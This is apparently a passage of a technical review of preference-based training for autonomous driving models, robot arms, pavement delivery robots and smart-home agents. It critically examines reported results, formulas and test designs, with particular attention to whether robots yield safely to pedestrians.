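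The clips are also short. In five seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.1 metres per second covers 5.5 metres, so on a wider road the test ends before she has crossed. Open-loop tests also miss the build-up of small errors, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason for training beyond imitation. A car that brakes slightly late, for example, will be closer to the pedestrian at its next decision. Multi-PrefDrive and Drive My Way instead test preference-trained driving models in simulators that respond to the car.

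Recordings test a proposed path most fairly in the first moments after a pedestrian comes into view, before she has had time to respond to the car. Researchers could use only the pedestrian scenes in existing recordings to measure how soon the car would start to slow down on the proposed path and how far from her it would stop.

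## Experiments in simulators that react

In a closed-loop simulator, each action changes what the car or robot sees next, so small errors that open-loop tests miss can accumulate. A car travelling at 8 metres per second and heading one degree off course drifts sideways by 14 centimetres each second. Unless it corrects itself, it is 1.4 metres off after ten seconds, and its camera shows a view that few recordings contain. Yang and colleagues point out that training data includes few examples of drivers recovering from such errors.

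The driving experiments in this section use CARLA, the simulator in which Yang, Bhatt and colleagues ran their verified controllers. Other road users in CARLA can respond to the car, but only in ways somebody has programmed.

### Simulated pedestrians

CARLA's background pedestrians walk between points on a map of walkable ground. In a typical test scenario, a pedestrian stands at a fixed spot until the car comes within a set distance, then crosses the road at a set speed.

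A policy can pass this kind of test without yielding. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a lane 3.5 metres wide and starts walking at 1.1 metres per second when the car is 20 metres away. A car travelling at 8 metres per second reaches her path after 2.5 seconds, when she is 75 centimetres into the lane. A car travelling at 4 metres per second takes 5 seconds and arrives just as she leaves the lane, so it avoids her even if its policy never detected her.

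A pedestrian who follows a fixed script, like a recorded one, keeps walking whatever the car does, so braking early and gently gets the same result as stopping at the last moment. If pedestrians react by stopping for every approaching car, the test favors a policy that never yields, because it will have no collisions and finish its routes sooner. A better test would repeat each crossing with several kinds of pedestrian, including one who waits for the car to slow down and one who doesn't look. It would count both collisions and the times the pedestrian had to stop.

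### From a pair to a ranking

If a driver is approaching a pedestrian, slowing down without stopping is a mistake, but continuing at full speed is a worse one. *Multi-PrefDrive* (2025) trains a driving model on ranked lists that contain one preferred action and several rejected ones.

The training uses the *Plackett-Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater first picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If option $i$ has score $s_i$, the probability of a complete ranking is

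$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_M \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{M-1} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{M} e^{s_j}}$$

With two options, the product contains only one choice, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, with DPO's implied reward as the score, $s_i = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x))$.

Before training, the three actions in the ranking "stop", then "slow down", then "continue" all have a score of 0. The model gives "stop" a 1 in 3 chance of being picked first and "slow down" a 1 in 2 chance of being picked next, so the whole ranking has a probability of 1/6 and a loss of 1.79. If an update changes the three log-ratios to 0.5, 0.1 and -0.8, then with $\beta = 0.35$ the probability rises to 23% and the loss falls to 1.47.

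A ranking of three actions contains three ordinary pairs: stop over slow down, stop over continue, and slow down over continue. Training with standard DPO on all three pairs would therefore be a useful control for any Plackett-Luce result, because it would separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the extra comparisons.

### PrefDrive and Multi-PrefDrive

The University of Tokyo group behind Multi-PrefDrive had first applied standard DPO to the same kind of driving model in *PrefDrive* (2025). Both projects fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters. In the later one, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues compared the trained models with LMDrive, an existing language-model driver, on two CARLA maps:

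| Training | Town 01 overall score | Town 01 infrastructure collisions | Town 01 red-light violations | Town 04 overall score | Town 04 red-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, no preference training | 53.00 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 60.11 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 56.12 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 62.81 | 0.12 |
| Plackett-Luce | 58.85 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 63.69 | 0.00 |

The headline figure of 83.6% fewer infrastructure collisions comes from Town 01, where the score fell from 0.73 to 0.12. In Town 04, every method scored zero on this measure, including LMDrive. The table gives no unit, but CARLA results usually count infractions per kilometre. If these do, the car went from hitting infrastructure about every 1.4 kilometres to about every 8 kilometres, which is still far too often for a real street.

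Standard DPO accounts for about three quarters of that fall. The improvements in the DPO row match the percentages reported for PrefDrive, so that row may be the PrefDrive model. If it is, the extra gain from ranking may partly reflect more training data, because PrefDrive used 74,040 driving sequences and Multi-PrefDrive used 148,080.

The results table doesn't include collisions with pedestrians or other vehicles. Infrastructure collisions are a poor substitute, because a car can avoid walls and lamp posts by steering well, while yielding depends mostly on when it brakes. Training could even discourage yielding, because the rejected actions include "overcautious" ones as well as aggressive and inattentive ones, according to Tsukada Lab's *Multi-PrefDrive* project description. If the rules for making these examples classed stopping for someone still on the pavement as overcautious, training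 would make the car less likely to stop for them.

### Giving pedestrian scenes more weight

A follow-up, *Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization* (Li, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), shows in more detail where such rankings can come from. The preferred action comes from CARLA's built-in expert. A program creates two or three rejected actions by altering the steering or speed, or by ignoring a traffic light or pedestrian, and each receives one of four risk levels. At a red light, for example, slowing down without stopping ranks above driving through at full speed. The model therefore learns to rank risk from rules, without anyone comparing two drives.

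The dataset has 51,124 rankings, of which 1,577, or 3.1%, involve pedestrians. To make these count for more, the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.35 in pedestrian scenes and 0.12 in normal driving. A larger $\beta$ ties the policy more closely to the reference model, but it also makes each pair's first updates 2.9 times as strong. For a single pair, the smaller $\beta$ gives stronger updates only after the gap between the two log-ratios reaches about 6, by which time training has multiplied the odds of the preferred action by about 400. In a short training run, the stronger early updates probably matter more. However, turns receive the same high $\beta$ and are 13 times as common as pedestrian scenes, so most of the extra weight goes to turns.

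The team also added an imitation term. They report that without it, the probability of the expert's action fell during training, so likelihood displacement also affects a language model that outputs driving actions.

| Training | Driving score | Avoidance of infractions (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 53.74 | 0.869 |
| DPO | 55.63 | 0.880 |
| Plackett-Luce | 55.87 | 0.880 |
| Plackett-Luce, scene-dependent β | 56.42 | 0.887 |
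| The same, plus imitation term | 58.26 | 0.891 |

The driving score is the share of the route that the car completes, reduced for each infraction. On this test, ranking beat standard DPO by only 0.24 points, compared with 2.73 in Town 01 and 0.88 in Town 04 in the earlier study. The imitation term helped much more. A separate set of runs held $\beta$ at 0.2 and varied the term's weight, and its best score was also 58.26. If both figures are correct, the scene-dependent $\beta$ added nothing once the imitation term was present. Making the imitation term's weight ten times larger cut the score to 53.79, almost exactly the supervised result.

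Their training curves all start at a loss near 0.69, the value for a single pair, but the Plackett-Luce formula gives 1.79 for three options and 3.18 for four. The code may scale the loss or split the rankings into pairs, which could help explain why ranking made so little difference.

The test consisted of 12 routes, each driven five times. Ten emphasised left or right turns. The results don't include a separate rate for pedestrian collisions, although the simulator can detect them.

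### Pairs from takeovers

When a safety driver takes over from an automated car, what the driver did and what the car was about to do form a natural preference pair. Companies record these interventions but seldom publish them, so Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *TakeAD*, using a camera-based driving network rather than a language model.

1. The trained policy drives in CARLA while an expert program runs alongside it. This program, PDM-Lite, reads the exact positions and speeds of all road users from the simulator.
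2. The expert takes over if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount.
3. The expert drives for 2 seconds, and the system records the camera images and both sets of commands.
4. The policy first learns to imitate the expert in these situations. Preference training then favours the expert's action over what the latest version of the policy would have done.
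5. The updated policy drives again, and the process repeats.

This avoids a weakness of fixed datasets, whose rejected actions are often mistakes the policy no longer makes. The preference step uses SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and trains toward a minimum margin between the two actions.

TakeAD scored 12.5% higher than the best earlier system on the Bench2Drive tests in CARLA. That figure reflects the combined effect of new data, imitation, preference training and network design, so it doesn't measure the effect of preference training alone. The network design alone could reduce collisions, because two branches control the car and it brakes if either one signals braking.

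For yielding, what triggers a takeover matters more than the choice of loss. If the policy passes just in front of a pedestrian and she steps back, the expert may predict no collision and the steering may be correct, so no takeover occurs and no preference pair records the failure to yield. Takeovers are also limited to 2 seconds, while the pedestrian needs about 3 seconds to cross the lane. A car that brakes from 8 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared has only just stopped when the policy regains control.

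PDM-Lite's perfect knowledge creates another problem. It can brake for a child hidden behind a van, but the camera image paired with that action shows only the van. The policy could learn to slow down beside parked vans, which would often be sensible, but it can't learn which vans hide a child. A human safety driver would base labels only on what people can see.

### Driving style and safety

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted a VLA to individual drivers' habits. Thirty people drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals, and filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving. The model learned to link each profile to a way of driving. It also responds to instructions such as "I'm in a rush".

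The project uses reinforcement learning without preference pairs. For personal habits, the reward measures how closely the car's actions match the driver's. For spoken instructions, it is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. GPT-5 proposes the weights for each instruction and scene, and experts review them. The safety part checks whether the time to collision stays above a threshold. An aggressive instruction lowers that threshold, so the training accepts more danger.

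Safety did appear to change with style. The table gives driving scores on Bench2Drive, with the percentage of routes completed successfully in brackets:

| Model | Aggressive | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, the starting model | 78.6 (65.8) | 78.2 (65.9) | 78.2 (65.6) |
| Drive My Way, fixed reward weights | 82.2 (71.0) | 82.0 (70.6) | 81.5 (71.1) |
| Drive My Way, weights that depend on style | 79.5 (67.4) | 82.0 (71.0) | 82.7 (71.6) |

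Under aggressive instructions, the full model succeeded on about 4 percentage points fewer routes than under conservative ones. It still did slightly better than SimLingo, which supports the claim that personalisation preserved overall performance. The drop probably comes from giving speed more weight, because the version with fixed weights also used the looser time-to-collision threshold for aggressive instructions and its score didn't fall.

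These scores combine collisions with other failures. The researchers ended each route at the first collision, so a crash lowers the score substantially, but a near miss might not lower it at all. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction cut the average gap to the vehicle ahead by about 2 to 3 metres for four driver profiles. Driving scores fell for all four, in one case from 95.1 to 84.0. Each result covers only three routes, so one bad run could explain most of that drop. The dataset includes people driving through pedestrian-crossing scenarios, but the results give no separate score for them.

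Ten evaluators also compared the model's driving with each driver's own and gave average similarity ratings of 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, which shows that the model reproduced recognisable habits. The ratings don't measure whether drivers want their cars to copy those habits, and someone who drives fast may prefer a calmer car as a passenger. No one asked pedestrians for their views on the model's driving.

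A safer design would set one minimum time to collision for everyone and let style affect only acceleration, cornering and choice of lane. An impatient passenger could then get a quicker ride without reducing the safety margin for pedestrians.

### Ranking whole movements of a robot arm

Training robot arms requires preferences over long movements, which take people a long time to compare. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) automated the comparison for OpenVLA, described earlier. The robot tries each task five times. A VLM divides the task into stages such as grasping, moving and placing, and vision models locate important points such as the object and any obstacle. GPT-4o then writes a cost function for each stage that can penalise collisions or long paths. The best and worst attempts form a pair for trajectory-level DPO.

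The score for an attempt combines three parts:

$$R = 0.01\,\log \pi(\text{trajectory}) + 0.01\,e^{-(C_1 + \dots + C_S)} + 2\,I_{\text{success}}$$

The first part is the model's log-probability for the trajectory, $C_1$ to $C_S$ are the stage costs, and $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The middle part is a product of exponentials that depends only on the sum of the costs, so an early mistake counts no more than a late one. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that the product reflects how early mistakes affect later stages.

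The weights are also puzzling. If costs are never negative, the middle part can't exceed 0.01, while success adds 2, so the collision cost could decide only between attempts that otherwise scored almost the same. But Zhang and colleagues say the weights make the parts comparable, and removing the cost term lowered the average success rate in simulation from 43.1% to 36.8%. The code may therefore scale the costs differently from the published formula.

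To make the arm safer, the researchers lowered the threshold for collision costs. To make it faster, they lowered the one for path costs. They report these results for simulated and real arms:

| Version | Simulated collisions | Simulated success | Real collisions | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 66.5% | 27.5% | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| Task completion | 59.5% | 42.5% | 38.6% | 58.5% |
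| Efficiency | 57.5% | 38.5% | 58.5% | 51.7% |
| Safety | 46.0% | 37.0% | 29.8% | 54.3% |

The headline reduction of 37.44% in collisions is the average of two relative reductions, 31% in simulation and 44% on the real arm. Training for task completion alone cut the real arm's collision rate from 53.3% to 38.6%, since an arm that moves more accurately hits fewer things. Much of the real arm's improvement therefore didn't require a safety objective. Compared with task-only training, the safety objective lowered the collision rate by another 9 percentage points on the real arm and 13.5 points in simulation, but it also lowered the success rate by about 4 and 5.5 points, respectively.

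The efficiency version shows why the cost function needs to be chosen carefully. On the real arm, it succeeded far more often than the supervised model but also collided slightly more often, an increase that a trainer who checked only success would have missed.

GRAPE also provides evidence on whether to compare steps or whole trajectories. Its trajectory-level method averaged 50.3% success on the real arm, against 39.3% for step-level DPO, and used only 30 selected trajectories from 15 tasks as preference data. This supports comparing whole trajectories for short tasks with a clear result, such as putting a banana in a bowl. A crossing is harder to judge by its result, because a robot can reach the far side but frighten people on the way.

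All these collisions were with objects, and even the safest version hit something in nearly half of its simulated attempts. If a person's hand were between the banana and the bowl, the cost function would need to treat it differently from a soup tin, and someone would need to check that GPT-4o had written the function that way.

### Limits on harm, and what later work changed

SafeVLA (2025) also trains robot models for safety, but it uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Its training objective is the constrained one described earlier, which sets a separate limit on harm.

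*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this approach often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current state. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can comfortably avoid harm, and rewards getting back to safety when it is close to losing that ability. A VLM assigns the safety scores using a written rubric. On five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

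GRAPE's safety version also improved both safety and success over its supervised starting model, so the two goals needn't conflict when the original policy is poor. Its figures can't be ranked against ShieldVLA's, because GRAPE counts the share of attempts with a collision, while ShieldVLA measures accumulated safety penalties. A robot that bumps one object repeatedly could look much worse on ShieldVLA's measure than on GRAPE's.

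GRAPE scores a movement after the robot has made it. *SafeDojo* (2026) estimates collision risk before the robot moves, by training with a video model that predicts what the camera would see after a given action. The robot can then make mistakes in predicted scenes instead of real ones, but a video model trained on few examples of people flinching or stepping back will predict those reactions badly.

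Robots can also need a separate reward for moving smoothly. In *SmoothVLA*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of OpenVLA's movements from 0.374 to 0.402. Adding a penalty for jerk made the movements 13.8% smoother than ordinary reinforcement learning did. However, the penalty applies only to successful attempts, so violent and gentle failures both score zero, even though a violent one is more dangerous to anyone standing beside the arm.

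*VLSA* (2025) objects to relying on training at all, because a trained model's output is still probabilistic. It adds a separate safety layer that enforces limits while the robot runs, without further training of the VLA. On a delivery robot, such a layer could cap the speed whenever someone is within stopping distance, even if the policy has learned to keep driving. The layer would still depend on detecting the person, and it wouldn't determine whether the robot or the person should go first.

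## Trials on real robots

When a learned policy controls a real robot near people, an operator usually watches and takes over if the robot is about to make a mistake. As with the simulated takeovers in TakeAD, each takeover can supply a preference pair, with the operator's correction preferred to the action the policy was about to take.

At the crossing, the policy might plan a path straight across as a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the operator brakes. The software stores the planned path while the robot follows the operator's commands, which gives DPO the second behaviour that an ordinary recording lacks. The label is a judgement about the decision, because nobody finds out what the planned path would have led to. A lucky outcome therefore can't influence the label, whereas it can when raters compare clips.

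### What operators leave uncorrected

Human operators, like TakeAD's expert program, mostly take over to correct urgent errors. If a delivery robot passes 40 centimetres from a woman and makes her flinch, the operator has no time to correct it. Operators probably won't take over during a needless three-second stop either, because waiting is easier than steering. Takeover data therefore contains few examples of mild discomfort, or of excessive caution unless the robot gets stuck.

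Treating unlabelled actions as good can also produce wrong labels. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) label a robot arm's last ten actions before a takeover as bad and everything else as good, including whatever the policy did without interruption. Under this rule, the delivery robot's pass at 40 centimetres would count as good.

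Late takeovers cause similar errors. At 20 actions a second, ten actions cover half a second, or 55 centimetres at walking pace. If the robot should have slowed down three seconds before the operator reacted, the rule labels most of the actions in those three seconds as good.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead copy the preference from each takeover to the next few positions on the policy's predicted path. If braking is better than driving on at 3 metres from a pedestrian, it is also better at 2 metres. Steering corrections don't copy as well, because a left turn that avoids the pedestrian from 3 metres away may hit her from 1 metre away. Copying further ahead covers more of the dangerous states but makes more of the labels wrong, and they prove a bound that reflects this trade-off. Their software also shows the operator the predicted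 path, so the operator can step in sooner and with less guesswork. They tested the method in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, without a language model.

### Bad examples without accidents

Letting a robot try out bad actions near people is too dangerous, so trainers have to collect failures that an operator stops in time. The data therefore shows the start of a failure but seldom its outcome. It also becomes scarcer as the policy improves, because a robot that needs one operator takeover a day produces one preference pair a day.

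For *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) staged and recorded about 100 short drives in which a legged robot was heading for a collision or other unsafe behaviour, and cut each one off before that happened. They wanted these drives to balance a public dataset in which nearly every drive went well.

Artificial errors are easier to produce than real ones, but training on them may not teach a policy to avoid its actual mistakes. As a comparison for their own method, Xia and colleagues ran DPO with bad actions made by adding random noise to the policy's predictions. Average success on four simulated arm tasks fell from 40.5% to 37.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to the lack of real errors. This is plausible because noise makes a path wobble, whereas a policy that fails to detect a pedestrian can produce a smooth path that hits them.

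### How FlowPilot learns from takeovers

The most direct evidence from a real pavement comes from FlowPilot, a camera-based motion policy, not a language model, developed at UCLA and described in *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers consider vision-language models (VLMs) difficult to use on compact pavement robots because of their delay, computing needs and battery use. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) reports that VLMs often take from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds to respond, whereas motion control near people commonly needs ten or more updates a second. However, FlowPilot's robots sent their camera images over a network to an external computer, which ran the policy, so the trial doesn't show that FlowPilot can run on board. A similar arrangement would reduce the battery use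 of a VLM robot but wouldn't remove the delay.

FlowPilot first learned by imitation from 300 hours of driving by 281 remotely operated robots. It uses about half a second of video and a GPS goal to plan a path for the next four seconds. A scoring network assigns probabilities to 64 typical paths, called *modes*, such as a gentle stop or a straight run at full speed. A flow generator refines a mode into an exact path.

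Preference training used about 13,000 frames of takeover data, or 11 minutes at 20 frames a second. Some came from people correcting real robots, and some from a simulator in which a program acted as the operator. Training matches each path in a pair to its nearest mode, then lowers this loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log p(h^+) - \log p(h^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here $h^+$ is the mode nearest the operator's path and $h^-$ is the mode nearest the policy's. Suppose the scoring network assigns a probability of 20% to stopping ($h^+$) and 60% to driving on ($h^-$). With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 1.39. If training changes these probabilities to 50% and 30%, the loss falls to 0.47. A separate penalty keeps all 64 probabilities near their original values, which limits the likelihood problem described earlier.

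The generator is trained differently. For the preferred mode, it learns to reproduce the operator's path. For the rejected mode, training pulls it back towards the typical path for that mode instead of pushing it away from the path the policy had planned. He and colleagues explain that pushing directly against a continuous movement can make training unstable and damage similar movements that are good. For example, FlowPilot should choose to drive straight over a crossing less often when a pedestrian is there, but it should still be able to do so when the crossing is empty.

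This design probably works better for coarse choices than for fine ones. If the operator gives a pedestrian slightly more room than the policy planned, both paths may belong to the same mode. The two terms in the loss then cancel, so the scoring network learns nothing from the comparison. The generator also receives conflicting targets, the operator's path and the typical one.

### The street trial

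He and colleagues tested FlowPilot on a wheeled robot and a robot dog, over 16 routes with a total length of about 2.8 kilometres:

| Measure | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distance under human control | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Normalised intervention rate | 0.073 | 0.035 |
| Share of distance driven in a socially compliant way | 0.904 | 0.928 |
| Share of time driven in a socially compliant way | 0.916 | 0.939 |

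If each version drove every route once, the operator controlled the robot for about 56 metres before preference training and 34 metres after. The normalised intervention rate is the number of takeovers divided by distance, but the researchers don't state the unit of distance. If the rate is per 100 metres, there were about two takeovers before training and one after. If it is per 10 metres, there were about 20 and 10, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

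The main trial is therefore too short to show how large the improvement is, but a longer one adds some support. Over ten runs at dusk and at night, totalling about 17.8 kilometres, He and colleagues again found fewer takeovers and better compliance after preference training.

In the street comparison, FlowPilot had an intervention rate of 0.073 after imitation alone, against 0.304 for the best of the three older systems. After preference training the rate fell to 0.035, which may be partly due to better steering. One stated aim of the training is to adapt the policy to a particular robot's camera and mechanics, and a robot that stays on the pavement more reliably needs fewer takeovers even if it treats pedestrians no differently. In simulation, preference training beat imitation of the same kind of corrections, but the street trial didn't include that comparison.

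Operators' judgement is both the training label and the main test measure. A lower intervention rate shows the policy does fewer things operators object to, which is useful to a delivery company but doesn't establish that pedestrians are safer. If the operator knew which version was driving, they could also have waited slightly longer before taking over, and with so few takeovers, that could change the result. A stronger test would keep the operator from knowing the version and measure the robot's distance from each pedestrian.

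After preference training, the robot was still non-compliant for 7.2% of the distance, or about 200 metres, but the operator drove for only about 34 metres. Most of the non-compliant driving therefore caused no takeover and produced no preference pair. Some of it may not have bothered anyone, because He and colleagues include staying on the pavement and off the grass in their description of safe and compliant driving.

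None of the four measures assesses yielding separately. The researchers show examples of FlowPilot slowing down and yielding in crowds, but also of it stopping too much. In a narrow passage, it stopped repeatedly between pedestrians and other robots. At a crossing with traffic lights, it didn't move while a pedestrian remained nearby, until the operator intervened.

Training on that kind of takeover could make the robot yield less, because the preference pair would favour "go" over "stop" with a pedestrian in view. That preference is sensible if the robot has been waiting for a minute, but FlowPilot's input covers only the last half second, so it can look the same after a long wait as when a pedestrian has just arrived. Adding the waiting time to the input would let the model learn the difference.

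### Good and bad labels for robot arms

Xia and colleagues trained a language-model agent from human takeovers, using a method they call human-assisted action preference optimisation. Their main model was OpenVLA, the robot-arm VLA described earlier. The method doesn't need paired examples of a good and a bad action from the same position. The researchers point out that such pairs are hard to collect because many physical actions can't be undone. If a gripper knocks a block off the table, for instance, the scene has changed before anyone can demonstrate the better grasp.

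The method builds on KTO, which EMPlan's developers also used, and learns from single actions labelled good or bad. If $r$ is an action's log-ratio, as in DPO, training raises the value

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z_0) & \text{for a good action} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{for a bad action} \end{cases}$$

where $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. A good action gains value when its log-ratio rises above this baseline, and a bad action when its log-ratio falls below it.

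The weights address a problem with movement tokens. In the earlier example of a robot with 256 speed tokens, neighbouring tokens differ by only 0.6 centimetres per second. Ordinary token training treats a choice of the neighbouring token as an error, just as it does a choice at the other end of the scale. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the tokens back into movements and measure the distance $l$ between the policy's current prediction and the recorded action. Dividing $l$ by the total for the training batch gives $w$, which sets the weights:

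$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

Good actions count more if the policy is far from reproducing them, and bad actions count more if the policy would still do something similar. With both $\beta$ values at 5, a good action gets a weight of 0.78 if $w = 0.3$ and 0.10 if $w = 0.02$. A bad action gets 0.22 and 0.90 for the same values of $w$. One drawback is that an action's weight depends on which other actions are in its batch.

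The researchers also exclude the gripper from the penalty for a bad action, because an arm may move to the wrong place while correctly keeping its gripper closed. Similarly, if a pavement robot approaches a pedestrian too fast but steers correctly, training should penalise only its speed.

For the main real-arm test, the robot had to pick up a square piece and fit it onto a stick. OpenVLA first learned from 100 demonstrations, and the researchers then collected 20 attempts with human takeovers. They tested each version 20 times in each of four conditions:

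| Training after the demonstrations | Usual set-up | Stick moved | New tablecloth | New stick colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Imitation, including the corrections | 65% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Trajectory-level preferences, as in GRAPE | 75% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Good and bad labels with reweighting | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% |

Across all four conditions, successes rose from 25 out of 80 to 45, which is very unlikely to be luck. Imitation produced 22, which shows that demonstrating the correction wasn't enough on this task and that the policy benefited from a training method that also used the failures. On two other real tasks, the method raised success from 70% to 90% and from 85% to 100%.

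The contribution of the reweighting is less certain. Based on the individual results for the four simulated tasks, the full method averaged 48% and plain KTO averaged 44.5%. The paper reports an average of 43.5% for KTO, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Nearly all of the difference between the methods came from one coffee-making task, and they tied on two others.

These results are good evidence that human takeovers can improve a VLA, at least on short object-handling tasks. Success was easy to define, nobody needed to share the workspace, and an arm that missed the stick could try again. The results may not carry over to robots that move around pedestrians, because such a robot may not be able to retry after a mistake.

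### A navigation reward from yes-or-no answers

HALO is closer to RLHF, because it learns a reward model before training a policy. It uses an image network and no language model. People annotated about 107,000 frames recorded while operators drove robots around a university campus. They answered five questions about each scene: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. Annotators could carry their answers forward until something in the scene changed.

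Annotators answered questions rather than comparing two behaviours. A program generated many possible speeds and turns, ranked them by closeness to the operator's action, and adjusted the ranking using the annotators' answers. The reward model learned these rankings with the Plackett-Luce formula. The operator's action ranks first unless an annotator reports a problem, so HALO shares some of the weakness of imitation. At the crossing, if the operator drove on, driving on still ranks first even if an annotator answers that the robot can slow down.

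In scenes marked as dangerous, the published formula multiplies every score by a negative number, which would put the corrective action last. But Seneviratne and colleagues state that this action always ranks first, so the code may handle these scenes differently.

HALO was tested on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot, in three places with pedestrians. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. IQL and TD3-BC are methods for training a policy on recorded data.

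| Method | Outdoor crosswalk | Low light | Corridor with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner with lidar | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Hand-written reward, IQL | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| HALO reward, IQL | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| HALO reward, TD3-BC | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| HALO reward added to a planner | 7 | 7 | 4 |

With IQL, HALO's reward led to 25 successes out of 30, compared with 6 for the hand-written reward. But with TD3-BC, HALO's reward led to only 9, so a good reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. The conventional planner did as well as HALO outdoors and slightly better in low light. HALO did clearly better in the corridor, where lidar failed to detect the glass.

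Success rates also missed differences in how much room the robot gave people. In low light, the IQL policy reached its goal more often than the planner with HALO's reward and scored better on similarity to a human operator's path, but it tended to pass closer to pedestrians. A trainer who looked only at those two scores would choose the IQL policy.

HALO's robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle had left the camera's view. The reward model judges each action from a single image, so if a pedestrian moves out of the frame, the model has no information that she is still beside the robot. More preference labels wouldn't fix this. A memory of recent frames or a wider camera view would help more.

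### Language-model robots among people

*CHOP* (2026) comes closest to preference training a language-model robot for use around people. Its dataset adds more than one million human preference labels to recorded pavement scenes. Each label compares alternative paths through the same scene, which provides examples of bad paths without a robot having to drive them. The researchers used the labels to fine-tune three navigation policies, including OmniVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters. They also ran preference-trained policies on a four-legged robot among static and moving obstacles. The summary of that trial omits which policies ran and whether any of the moving obstacles were pedestrians, so it isn't clear evidence that a preference-trained VLA yields to people.

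Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Act on What You See*, tested OmniVLA with a real person, but used automatic labels instead of human preferences. They first found that the original model treated people and objects alike, making wider detours around whatever stood out visually. When they increased a pedestrian's contrast without moving her, the model gave her more room. A person in a grey coat at dusk might therefore get less space than a bright traffic cone.

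To change this, they digitally replaced pedestrians in recorded scenes with objects such as bins and trained the model to keep 15 centimetres further from the person. They then used the moments before near-collisions to teach it to slow down and stop, because the recordings contained almost no examples of stopping. On recorded test scenes, the number of frames with near-collisions fell from 2,460 to 334 out of 4,902. The model gave people only 4.5 centimetres of extra distance, rather than the intended 15.

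In the live test, a person walked up to the robot and stopped in front of it. The original model reached its goal in one run out of five and collided in another, while the retrained model reached its goal in all five without a collision. These results are encouraging, but five runs can't establish a low collision rate. Wang and colleagues also claim a 76% increase in real-world pedestrian clearance, but their detailed results for the real robot don't include clearance, and the figure matches the increase in obstacle clearance on the recorded scenes. They acknowledge that their measures don't yet cover yielding.

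A VLM can also choose only among paths that a planner has already checked for collisions. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people chose their preferred path in pavement images with three or four options. In most images, the VLM's top two choices included the most popular path. This test is lenient, because two random picks would include that path between half and two-thirds of the time. Separating path choice from collision avoidance is still appealing for yielding, since preference training could then change who goes first without changing how the robot avoids contact.

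*SOPD-SocialNav* (2026) describes a VLM running on a small wheeled robot in two staged scenes, one with two people talking and one with two people queuing. The model was trained not from preferences but by distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. It went around the people on the left, while the comparison models drove towards the queue. The people stood still in both scenes, so the trials did not test whether the robot would let someone go first.

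## User studies of agents that control household devices

A household agent's mistake can go unnoticed for hours, whereas an operator walking beside a delivery robot sees a mistake as it happens. For example, an agent might create a rule at 6 p.m. that turns the heating off overnight, and nobody notices until someone wakes up cold at 3 a.m. That person may not be the one who made the request. Preferences at home are mostly about comfort and timing, but also about privacy and whether the agent should ask before it acts.

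### From a request to device commands

Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, built IoTGPT, an agent for Samsung's SmartThings platform. It uses an off-the-shelf language model, GPT-4o by default. Given the request "make the bedroom ready for sleep", it works in three stages:

1. The model receives a list of the connected devices and splits the request into subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming the sleep light.
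2. It turns each subtask into commands in the platform's format, leaving blanks for values that the resident didn't specify, such as the temperature.
3. It fills the blanks from stored preferences, or with cautious defaults if there are none.

IoTGPT then runs the commands on simulated copies of the devices and returns any error messages to the model for correction. This catches a command that sets an air conditioner to an unsupported mode, but not one that will make the bedroom too cold. The resident can review and change the commands before they take effect. Direct commands then run immediately, while rules wait for a trigger, so a resident may approve a rule at dinner that doesn't run until hours later.

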